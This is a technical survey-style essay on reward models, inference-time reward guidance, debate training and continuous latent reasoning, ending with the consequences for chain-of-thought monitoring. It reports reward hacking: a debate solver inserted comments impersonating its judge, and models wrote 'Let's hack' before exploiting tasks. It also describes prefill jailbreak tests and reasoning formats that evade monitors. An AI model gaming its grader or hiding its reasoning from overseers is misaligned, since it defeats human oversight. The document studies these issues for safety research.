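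PPLM adjusted a language model's activations, which are continuous, and left the text already written fixed, so no gradient had to pass through a sampled token. But it typically needed 3 to 10 rounds of backpropagation per token. GeDi, a 2020 method that used a second language model's probabilities instead of gradients, was more than 30 times faster.

The 2026 methods reduce this cost by intervening less often. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, start from a complete draft. The program treats the logits at every position as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient descent, using the straight-through estimator and the loss

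$$-\lambda\, r(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The second term keeps the text likely under the language model. The program then resamples the first token from the improved logits. If the token has changed, the language model writes a new continuation, and the program keeps the new token only if the reward model scores the new answer higher. It then moves to the next token, skipping positions where the language model is confident or the gradient is small.

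The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Both search methods could use up to eight rollouts:

| Model | Single answer | Best of 8 | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 43.8% | 70.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion | 71.2% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 40.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

Most of the improvement over a single answer comes from best-of-8, which uses no gradient. GRPO training brought the first model to 70.8% without the extra computation on every question. The gradient does help the search find better candidates, since the program rejected 29% to 40% of those altered using the gradient, compared with about 66% of those resampled without it.

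Wang and colleagues report up to 40% fewer model calls than the sampling methods, but they count a pass over a complete sequence as one call, the same as generating one token. The two can take similar time on an idle processor, but the full pass does far more arithmetic, so the reduction in computing time would probably be smaller on a busy server.

Lin and Zhang (2026) measured running time directly in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. Their method, GGRO, intervenes only where the model is very uncertain about the next token. It uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token to insert there, then lets the model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this several times and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

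One of their tests was an attack in which someone writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model has to continue it. They also tested general knowledge and reasoning with MMLU-Pro. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with running times for 100 prompts:

| Method | Successful attacks | MMLU-Pro | Time, short replies | Time, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.0% | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
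| Best of 64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 201 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 54.0% | 252 minutes | 367 minutes |

GGRO was slower than best-of-64 on short replies but more than three times as fast on long ones. The gradient mattered most for safety. When GGRO ran without it and chose among ordinary samples at the same points, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 26% to 38%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only 1.1 points. These attacks make good continuations rare, so changing a word helps more than drawing more samples. GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64.

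As Lin and Zhang allowed more computation, the accuracy of best-of-n on MMLU-Pro peaked and then fell, even though the reward kept rising, while GGRO's accuracy kept improving. Lin and Zhang attribute this difference mostly to GGRO's narrower search, which considers fewer than ten candidates at a time, so it isn't clear that a gradient is inherently harder to exploit.

### Guiding diffusion language models

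For diffusion language models, *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* sets the mix of blended and real tokens by a simple formula. If $H$ is the entropy of the prediction at a position and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, the real token gets a weight of

$$w = \frac{H}{\log K}$$

and the blend gets the rest. The entropy is zero when the model is certain and $\log K$ when every token is equally likely. For an even choice between two words it is only 0.69, and $\log K$ is around 11, so the reward model receives a mixture that is about 94% blend.

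The researchers tested the guidance method on Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, generating four answers to each prompt. On one set of prompts, guidance raised the average reward of the best answer from 2.99 to 3.91. Scores from a separate judge model, which was not used for guidance, rose less, from 4.15 to 4.25. Using only blended tokens gave similar results, with a reward of 3.95 and a judge score of 4.22. At a lower sampling temperature, where the four unguided answers were probably much alike, the judge's score rose from 3.74 to 4.22. With more than four gradient steps per pass, the judge's scores collapsed, a sign that the method had begun to exploit the reward model.

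The method can work even when the diffusion model and the reward models share only part of their vocabulary. A second diffusion model, LLaDA, shared only about half its tokens with the reward models. The program gave the other tokens no gradient, and guidance still beat best-of-four.

The team also trained both models with a supervised loss to imitate their own guided answers, so the reward's gradient affected the weights only through the text it had helped produce. After the same number of training steps, this method reached a higher reward than a version of GRPO for diffusion models in all four settings. But it learned faster in elapsed time in only one of them, because backpropagation through the reward model slowed the generation of every answer.

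## What training on sampled text asks of the overseer

Guiding an answer with a reward model's gradient requires a differentiable grader. PPO, GRPO and best-of-n sampling need only a score for each answer, but they need more scores than people can supply, so developers use substitutes for most of the grading. Any source of scores will work, so they have had many to choose from.

### More judgments than people can give

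Ziegler and colleagues trained their summarizer on 2 million of its own summaries, in about 3,900 batches of 512. They used 60,000 human comparisons to train a reward model, which graded the summaries. If each comparison had instead graded one summary directly, the comparisons would have run out after 117 batches.

Training needs a reward model mainly because the judge is human, although the discreteness of text also increases the number of samples. Developers of image generators train reward models too. A pathwise method would depend on a reward model even more than PPO does, because it needs the gradient of the reward, which no person can give.

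The human judgments were also noisy. When two labellers each picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time. The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy's output changed.

Collecting new comparisons throughout training had improved the summaries, but the team decided against doing it again for three reasons. The software was complicated, since labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning all ran at once and a bug in one broke the whole process. Experiments were hard to debug because nobody could change one part at a time. And by the time the labelling company spotted a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's choices. The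 team recommended collecting comparisons in batches instead and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. All three problems would arise just as easily with an image generator.

One accident showed how little labellers could do beyond choosing between samples. A code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind labellers had been told to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop the training.

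The summarizer learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively, and they slightly preferred a program that copied the first three sentences. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeller can quickly confirm that a copied sentence is accurate. The reward model had probably learned the labellers' preferences quite well, including their preference for copied sentences. The policy would have learned to copy even if a gradient could have passed through the sampled words.

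### Over-optimization

Reward models also make mistakes, and a policy trained on one for long enough will learn to exploit them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how this happens in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the large model.

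The large model's score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fitted these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats and returns to its starting value at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve bends down more gradually.

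Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Larger policies did not over-optimize more than smaller ones. The KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence but not the true reward, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

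Part of the shortfall arises because selecting answers with high proxy scores also selects for errors that happen to raise those scores. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise have bell curves of equal width, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy's score. Such noise can shrink the gain but can't make the true reward fall, so the proxies must also go wrong in some other way, for example by overrating unusual answers.

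The 2022 experiments gave no clean formula for the effect of more human data. Aouad and colleagues supply one by combining the two limits in their simplified model. The gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

for a divergence of $K$ nats and $M$ comparisons. The spread of true rewards is $\sigma$, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula suggests how far to let a policy move, since divergence beyond the second term can't raise the limit. With 60,000 comparisons, that term is 11.7 nats if $p = 1$ and 7.1 if $p = 0.01$. It also puts a discouraging price on human labour. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

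Over-optimization occurs with or without the score-function estimator. It affects best-of-n, which uses no gradient, and image generators trained on the reward's gradient. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and its relatives, which have no separate reward model, when GPT-4's evaluations are used as a proxy for true quality. All these methods infer what people want from a limited number of judgments.

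### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give a weak training signal. In the earlier two-token example, the gradient was $0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.24$ because the rewards were 1 and 0. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same, but the gradient is only 0.0048.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the rewards over the policy's own answers. If the standard deviation of the rewards falls to a tenth, $V$ falls to a hundredth and this minimum time becomes about 4.6 times as long. More variance in the rewards is therefore better, unlike variance in a gradient estimate.

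To test this, they treated one strong reward model as the truth and trained others on its preferences. Some of these learned from the policy's own answers, some from stored answers by other models, and some from a mixture. They also built a version of the true reward with the same ranking but compressed scores, and put all the rewards on a common scale:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
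|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each reward with leave-one-out REINFORCE. The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate rewards. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The advantage is temporary, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward stops improving sooner and may get worse. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two, though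 these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

Best-of-n doesn't have this weakness, because it uses only the ranking. GRPO should also be less affected when the scores are uniformly compressed, because dividing by the group's standard deviation spreads them out again, though this also amplifies any noise in them.

Discreteness is part of the cause here. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so its result doesn't depend on sampling noise. A policy that chooses among separate answers can learn only from the differences between their scores. By contrast, an image generator that makes nearly the same picture every time can still improve even though its rewards hardly vary, because the gradient of the reward with respect to the picture shows how to change it.

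### Graders that need no derivative

For code and formal proofs, a policy gradient can take its reward from unit tests or a proof checker, but many other tasks have no such test. Developers may then write a rubric, a list of requirements for a good answer, and have a language model check whether an answer meets each one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between human and machine labels. Collecting human labels delays training, and they can become outdated as the policy changes. Machine labels vary in quality, and the models that produce them are easy to fool. Fixing these problems often brings human experts back to design rubrics and select data. The experts then set the criteria once instead of reading each answer, which suits a gradient estimator that uses thousands of grades per step.

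### Judges that write out their reasoning

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of learned grader. A discriminative reward model outputs a number directly, like the reward models in InstructGPT. A generative reward model generates its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. It can use the model's ability to follow instructions and work through a problem, but its reasoning consists of sampled tokens.

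Suppose a judge reads a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, writes some reasoning $z$, and then names the better answer. The probability that it prefers A is

$$P(A \mid x, y_A, y_B) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, y_A, y_B)\; P(A \mid x, y_A, y_B, z)$$

Changing a word in answer A can affect the verdict by changing the reasoning $z$ that the judge writes, or by changing the verdict that follows a given $z$. Backpropagation with $z$ held fixed captures only the second effect, because the sampled tokens block gradients through the first. The second effect may be small, because a judge that has just written "so A is better" is nearly certain to choose A whatever happens to the answer's embeddings. Wang and colleagues observe that verdict probabilities often collapse onto one choice after written reasoning.

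The same problem arises in training the judge itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, train judges to give numerical scores. Their method takes the average score under the judge's final probabilities, so a judge that gives "4" a probability of 0.7 and "5" a probability of 0.3 has a score of 4.3. If the correct score is 5, the squared error is 0.49, and the reward $r_\theta$ is this error with a minus sign, plus a term for the probability of the correct score. An all-or-nothing reward would treat a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong. Because $r_\theta$ depends on the judge's own weights, the gradient has two parts:

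$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[r_\theta(x,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,r_\theta(x,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,z)\,\big]$$

The first term is REINFORCE for the sampled reasoning, and the second is ordinary backpropagation through the final score. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, this raised the correlation with the correct scores by 8.4 points (out of 100) over supervised training. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) instead uses one network to write the reasoning and a scalar reward model to read it, and trains the two together so that the reasoning leads to better scores.

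A gradient sent from the judge back to the policy's answer would split in a similar way. The part that runs through the judge's reasoning would need the score function, which brings back the variance that a pathwise gradient was supposed to avoid. Methods such as GRADE therefore have fewer graders to work with as developers turn to judges that reason in text. Distillation can sometimes reverse this. *Z-Reward* (2026), a method for grading images, distils a reasoning judge into a smaller model that scores pictures directly. Its score should again have a usable gradient because the model doesn't write out any reasoning first.

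### Whether better judges make better teachers

Wang and colleagues trained one grader of each kind on the same preferences. The generative one was much better at ranking answers, but most of its advantage vanished when both supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the usual way of turning a verdict into a reward, which is to use the probability of the verdict token. In their method, the generative grader compares the policy's answers with one another, and each answer gets a reward proportional to its number of wins. Comparing every pair of eight answers takes 28 verdicts, so a version that needs fewer verdicts compares each answer with a few fixed reference answers. The method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 35.8% to 41.3%.

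They also argue that the number of wins reflects how much better one answer is than another. This is doubtful if the judge is consistent, because eight answers will then always get zero, one, two and so on up to seven wins, whether they differ greatly or hardly at all.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a sharper reversal in creative writing. They trained judges of several sizes to imitate a 32-billion-parameter judge that had learned from votes on Reddit stories. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than judges that answered immediately. But when the judges chose between a policy's new stories for online DPO, those that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

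When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the immediate judge peaked at a rating of 961, on a scale like the one used for chess players. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. Some earlier, less accurate versions of the reasoning judge trained better policies than the final version did.

The experiment can't show that written reasoning caused the difference, because the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and the others with supervised training. The large judge that rated the policies also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared some tendencies with the non-reasoning judges. A limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the result agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy on a fixed test doesn't reliably predict how useful a grader will be for training.

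### Training models to argue

A judge may be unable to assess an answer unaided but able to follow an argument about it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for such cases in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing positions, and a weaker model or a person decides which position is right.

Developers have trained debaters with most of the methods used for single answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that an earlier team used DPO to train debaters on questions about stories, assigning each debater the wrong side half the time. Another team used best-of-n as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used reinforcement learning.

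In their version, one model plays both roles. As solver, it writes a solution to a math problem, and as critic, it argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker, frozen judge reads both and writes its own assessment before deciding whether the final answer is correct. If a fraction $r$ of the judge's votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$.

The judge's verdict is a random draw, so the program samples eight verdicts and averages them. If the judge favors the solver 75% of the time, a single verdict has a variance of 0.19 and the average of eight has a variance of 0.02. The extra calls are needed because the judge writes its verdict as sampled text, whereas a scalar reward model would give the same number each time.

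Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the rewards it gave rose while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

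Debate worked only with restrictions on the critic. In early runs the critic won nearly every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured, so the team limited critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something like this prevents it. The team told one critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured attacking them, and it became as adversarial as a critic told to attack. Letting the solver answer the critic helped when the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words.

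*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* finds that success requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also matters whether the judge is a person or a language model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both kinds of judge assessed debates on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser assigned to one side did not help. Language models showed no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance.

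These debaters had no special training, so the study doesn't contradict the gains in mathematics. People gained more reliably from debate, but the five human experiments collected only 507 decisions in total, fewer than a single batch in Ziegler and colleagues' training. Human-judged debates would therefore probably have to be used to train a reward model or check an automatic judge.

### Provers and verifiers

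Prover–verifier games also use written arguments, but here the judge, called the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a prover is asked to write either correct solutions (the helpful role) or convincing wrong ones (the sneaky role). Its reward depends on the verifier's judgment and on whether the solution's correctness matches the assigned role. The aim is to make correct solutions easy to check.

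*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates solving a problem from explaining the solution. A solver finds the answer, and a "translator" turns its work into a proof that the verifier can check. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer in advance, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

A verifier that outputs a score directly is an ordinary differentiable network, so only the prover's discrete, sampled words prevent its gradient from reaching the prover's weights. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, the judge also samples its own reasoning, which blocks the gradient at a second point. With a human judge, there would be no gradient even if the debaters exchanged something continuous.

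### What a gradient between agents would carry

Foerster, Assael and colleagues compared the two kinds of connection in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agents had to invent a code to solve a shared task. In one method, RIAL, an agent chose a discrete message and learned from the reward that followed. In the other, DIAL, agents exchanged real numbers with added noise during training, so the receiver's gradient could pass back to the sender. After training, DIAL's agents rounded each number to 0 or 1.

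In one task, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to tell the other which it was, one bit at a time. They were rewarded only at the end. DIAL learned an optimal code, but RIAL failed to learn. In an easier puzzle with three agents, both methods succeeded, but DIAL learned considerably faster when the agents shared one network.

A simplified task illustrates the difference. A sender receives a random bit and sends a one-bit message to a receiver, which also receives another random bit and then acts. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on both bits and the action. Until the receiver has learned to use the message, every message earns zero on average, so the average reward gives the sender no basis for choosing between messages. The receiver's gradient varies with its inputs and action. These gradients don't cancel, and they give the sender information about how a different message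 would have changed the result.

Training debaters on verdicts alone gives up this kind of feedback. A losing critic's reward shows that the judge sided with the solver, but not which sentence failed to persuade. But the 2016 result probably overstates the loss for debate. RIAL used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each message, so the comparison doesn't measure REINFORCE or GRPO. The agents also cooperated and were free to invent a code, whereas debaters must write in a language the judge already understands.

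The judge's gradient would also point towards any way of changing its verdict, including exploiting its weaknesses, as it did when Clark and colleagues trained an image generator to fool a classifier. Withholding the gradient offers limited protection. The DeepMind solver learned to impersonate its judge from scores alone.

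## Reasoning in continuous vectors and the loss of readable text

DIAL's agents could learn from each other's gradients because they exchanged real numbers during training. The same idea works inside a single language model. Reasoning models normally write out a chain of thought before they answer, and every sampled token blocks the gradient. If the model passes a vector to its next step instead of a word, the gradient can flow through the reasoning, but people can no longer read it.

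### Coconut

A language model normally turns its last hidden state into logits, samples a token and takes that token's embedding as the next input. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips sampling and uses the hidden state itself as the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed it at Meta with GPT-2 and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). A token from GPT-2's vocabulary can carry at most 15.6 bits of information, whereas a hidden state in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers.

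Removing the sampling also simplifies the mathematics. When a model reasons in text, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over every text it might have written, as with the verdict of a judge that writes out its reasoning. Coconut's vectors $h_1, \dots, h_K$ are computed without sampling, so each question leads to only one chain of reasoning. The probability of the answer is therefore the single term $p_\theta(y \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_K)$, and backpropagation gives its exact gradient.

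The model first learns to predict written step-by-step solutions in full. Then, in stage $k$, vectors replace the first $k$ steps, one or two per step, and the usual prediction loss applies to the remaining text. With two vectors per step, a three-step solution at stage 2 becomes four vectors followed by the third step and the answer. This loss trains the vectors to help predict the remaining text, not to reproduce the deleted steps. Training is slow because each vector depends on the one before. A chain of $n$ vectors takes $n+1$ passes through the network in sequence, while ordinary training processes all the tokens of a text at once.

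Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ProsQA, logic puzzles that require finding a path through a web of invented categories:

| Training | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| No reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| The same stages, with identical "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |

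The fourth row tests the gradient most directly. The model in that row trained only on questions and answers, with an exact gradient through all its vectors, and did no better than a model that didn't reason at all. To do better, it first had to learn from written solutions. The last row shows that nearly all of Coconut's advantage on the puzzles came from the staged training, since pause tokens, which carry no message from one step to the next, did almost as well. In mathematics, the vectors beat pause tokens by 10 points, but written reasoning did better than both.

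Most of the research that followed also used small models and short chains. CODI, a 2025 method, trains a model's hidden states to match those of a teacher that reasons in text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies both methods on models of up to 4 billion parameters. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that existing methods typically use only about 10 vectors per problem.

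### Soft tokens

A soft token stays closer to language. It is a blend of token embeddings weighted by the model's own probabilities, like a Gumbel-softmax blend without the noise. In the example from the first section, the next input would be 0.44 times the embedding of "all", plus 0.33 times that of "the", and so on. The Soft Thinking technique (2025) uses soft tokens in existing models without further training. But as *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out, the blend is deterministic, so the same question always produces the same reasoning, and a policy gradient has no alternatives to compare.

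*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding Gaussian noise to each blend. The noisy vector then has a probability density with a simple score function, like the noisy images in DDPO. According to *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), Butt and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with a form of leave-one-out REINFORCE. The method doesn't need written solutions to imitate, and it handles hundreds of soft tokens. It worked best when the model was trained with soft tokens and then used ordinary tokens after training, which makes its reasoning text again.

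### SofT-GRPO

*SofT-GRPO* adds noise to the token probabilities instead of the blended vector. It argues that a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has components, so many different blends give the same vector, and if the noise is added to the vector, it is impossible to tell which token's probability to credit.

For each token $i$, the program computes $g_i = \log p_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is Gumbel noise, and turns these numbers into a blend with the Gumbel-softmax formula at a temperature of 0.1. It also stores them, because their log-density under the policy is easy to compute:

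$$\log p_\theta(g) = \sum_i \Big[-(g_i - \log p_i) - e^{-(g_i - \log p_i)}\Big]$$

The derivative with respect to $\log p_i$ is $1 - e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ when the policy hasn't changed since sampling. Its average is zero, as a score function's must be. If the answer is good, training favours tokens with positive noise over tokens with negative noise.

In the earlier draw, token A had a probability of 0.60 and noise of 0.37, and token B had a probability of 0.40 and noise of 1.03. The blend is 93% B. The derivative with respect to B's logit is 0.26, while ordinary REINFORCE would give 0.60 after sampling B. Averaged over all the draws that B wins, the new derivative is also 0.60, but its overall variance is higher, at 0.52 against 0.24 for REINFORCE. In return, the method can credit several tokens in a blend at once.

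Although the blends are continuous, the program doesn't differentiate the reward through them. The final answer consists of ordinary sampled tokens, and a checker scores it 1 or 0, so the reward has no derivative to backpropagate. The program therefore treats the stored blends as fixed inputs and multiplies the score function by GRPO's advantage. When the correct answer is known, a developer could instead raise its probability by backpropagating through the reasoning, as Coconut does, but unit tests and judges don't provide a correct answer to train on.

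The main comparison was with ordinary GRPO on the same 40,315 training questions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per problem and with 32 attempts of which one must succeed:

| Model | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, SofT-GRPO | 32 attempts, untrained | 32 attempts, GRPO | 32 attempts, SofT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61.3% | 61.4% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 85.2% |
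| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.6% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 73.7% | 73.7% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 90.2% |

With one attempt per problem, SofT-GRPO and GRPO perform about the same. With 32 attempts, SofT-GRPO scores about 2 points higher, which suggests that it narrows the model's range of solutions less than GRPO does, but the evidence is thin. For the smallest model, about nine-tenths of the gain comes from solving four more problems across three small competition sets. The SofT-GRPO models also ran at a sampling temperature of 1, compared with 0.6 for the GRPO models, and a higher temperature by itself makes repeated attempts more varied. The paper reports, though, that the advantage holds at other temperatures.

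SofT-GRPO beat the figures that Butt and colleagues had reported for the Llama model, scoring 47.2% against 41.3% on MATH-500, but GRPO with ordinary tokens reached 48.3%.

The method also works only when the blends are close to real tokens. Raising the Gumbel-softmax temperature from 0.1 to 0.25 made training collapse, and so did letting very unlikely tokens into the blend. The paper attributes this to inputs unlike any embedding the model was pretrained on. At a temperature of 0.1, the most probable tokens still formed readable reasoning, although some blends combined opposites such as "Yeah" and "No".

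### Larger models

The larger experiments of 2026 mostly use a more limited form of continuous reasoning, the looped transformer, which sends each token through some of its layers more than once before predicting the next token. The extra computation is all differentiable, but the model still samples words and can still write out its reasoning. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes several examples, including ByteDance's Ouro, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. A September 2026 study, SMELT, trained looped models with up to 54 billion parameters and estimated that they need 7% to 18% less training computation than conventional ones to reach the same loss.

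The nearest reported case in a commercial product is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before its release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used a looping technique and would reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI has not confirmed the looping. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Even if the report is right, then, Astra differs greatly from Coconut, which replaces written reasoning steps with continuous vectors.

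### The case for readable reasoning

The report caused alarm because developers had come to rely on reading what their models write. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, sets out the argument for doing so. While a transformer computes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can return to the first layer only as a sampled token, so any long enough sequence of dependent reasoning steps must pass through the text. Many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage that has to escape notice, probably need planning of that length. Because models learn from human language, they tend to use words in their normal senses, so a person or a monitoring program can follow the plan.

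Models also write down more than they need to. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which a model about to exploit a flaw in its task wrote "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, an AI policy director quoted in Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) said that the models' written reasoning was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

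On this argument, the sampled token that stops the gradient also makes monitoring possible. Looping weakens the argument by allowing more steps between tokens, and Coconut removes its premise. But discrete tokens alone aren't enough for monitoring. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) adds special reasoning tokens to the vocabulary that are discrete but aren't words.

Training can also make ordinary text less informative. When the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly reward reasoning for looking good, which is part of why the reasoning can be revealing. Step labels and other rewards on the reasoning itself remove that advantage, though Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards might make models reason more safely. They recommend that developers measure how well monitoring works, publish the results, and consider them before adopting a new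 architecture, but they don't ask developers to keep reasoning readable in all circumstances.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that people on both sides of the Astra dispute, including Pachocki, had signed that paper. Some critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it further. OpenAI published the measurements, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but reports that Astra is better aligned.

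Pachocki said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote two months later, partly supports this. It finds that models do more reasoning without text as pretraining makes them better at predicting text, but some architectural changes have the same effect. Better pretraining is the harder problem because no developer will give it up. Keeping the reasoning in words would therefore slow the loss of monitoring but not prevent it.

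### Unfaithful text and decoded vectors

Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, objects that the text was never a reliable record, because a model computes with activations and only translates to and from language at its input and output, losing information each time. Monitoring that depends on the model's words can therefore never be completely sound, and developers also need forms of containment that work whatever the model writes. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text is incomplete and present monitoring as one layer of protection among several. Mickens's argument also gives no reason to prefer reasoning in vectors, since it applies equally to probing activations for concepts that people have named.

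Others hope to decode the vectors. When Hao and colleagues converted Coconut's first vector in a mathematics problem into its most likely tokens, they often found intermediate results of the calculation. In one logic puzzle, they made the model continue in words after one vector, and it spread its probability over four categories, with 0.33 on the most likely one. After two vectors, it put 0.87 on a category from a different branch. They interpret this as a search that keeps several paths open. But a model using pause tokens instead of vectors solved the puzzles almost as often, so the pattern may not explain the accuracy. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of Coconut and CODI, warns in its title against treating such patterns as explanations.

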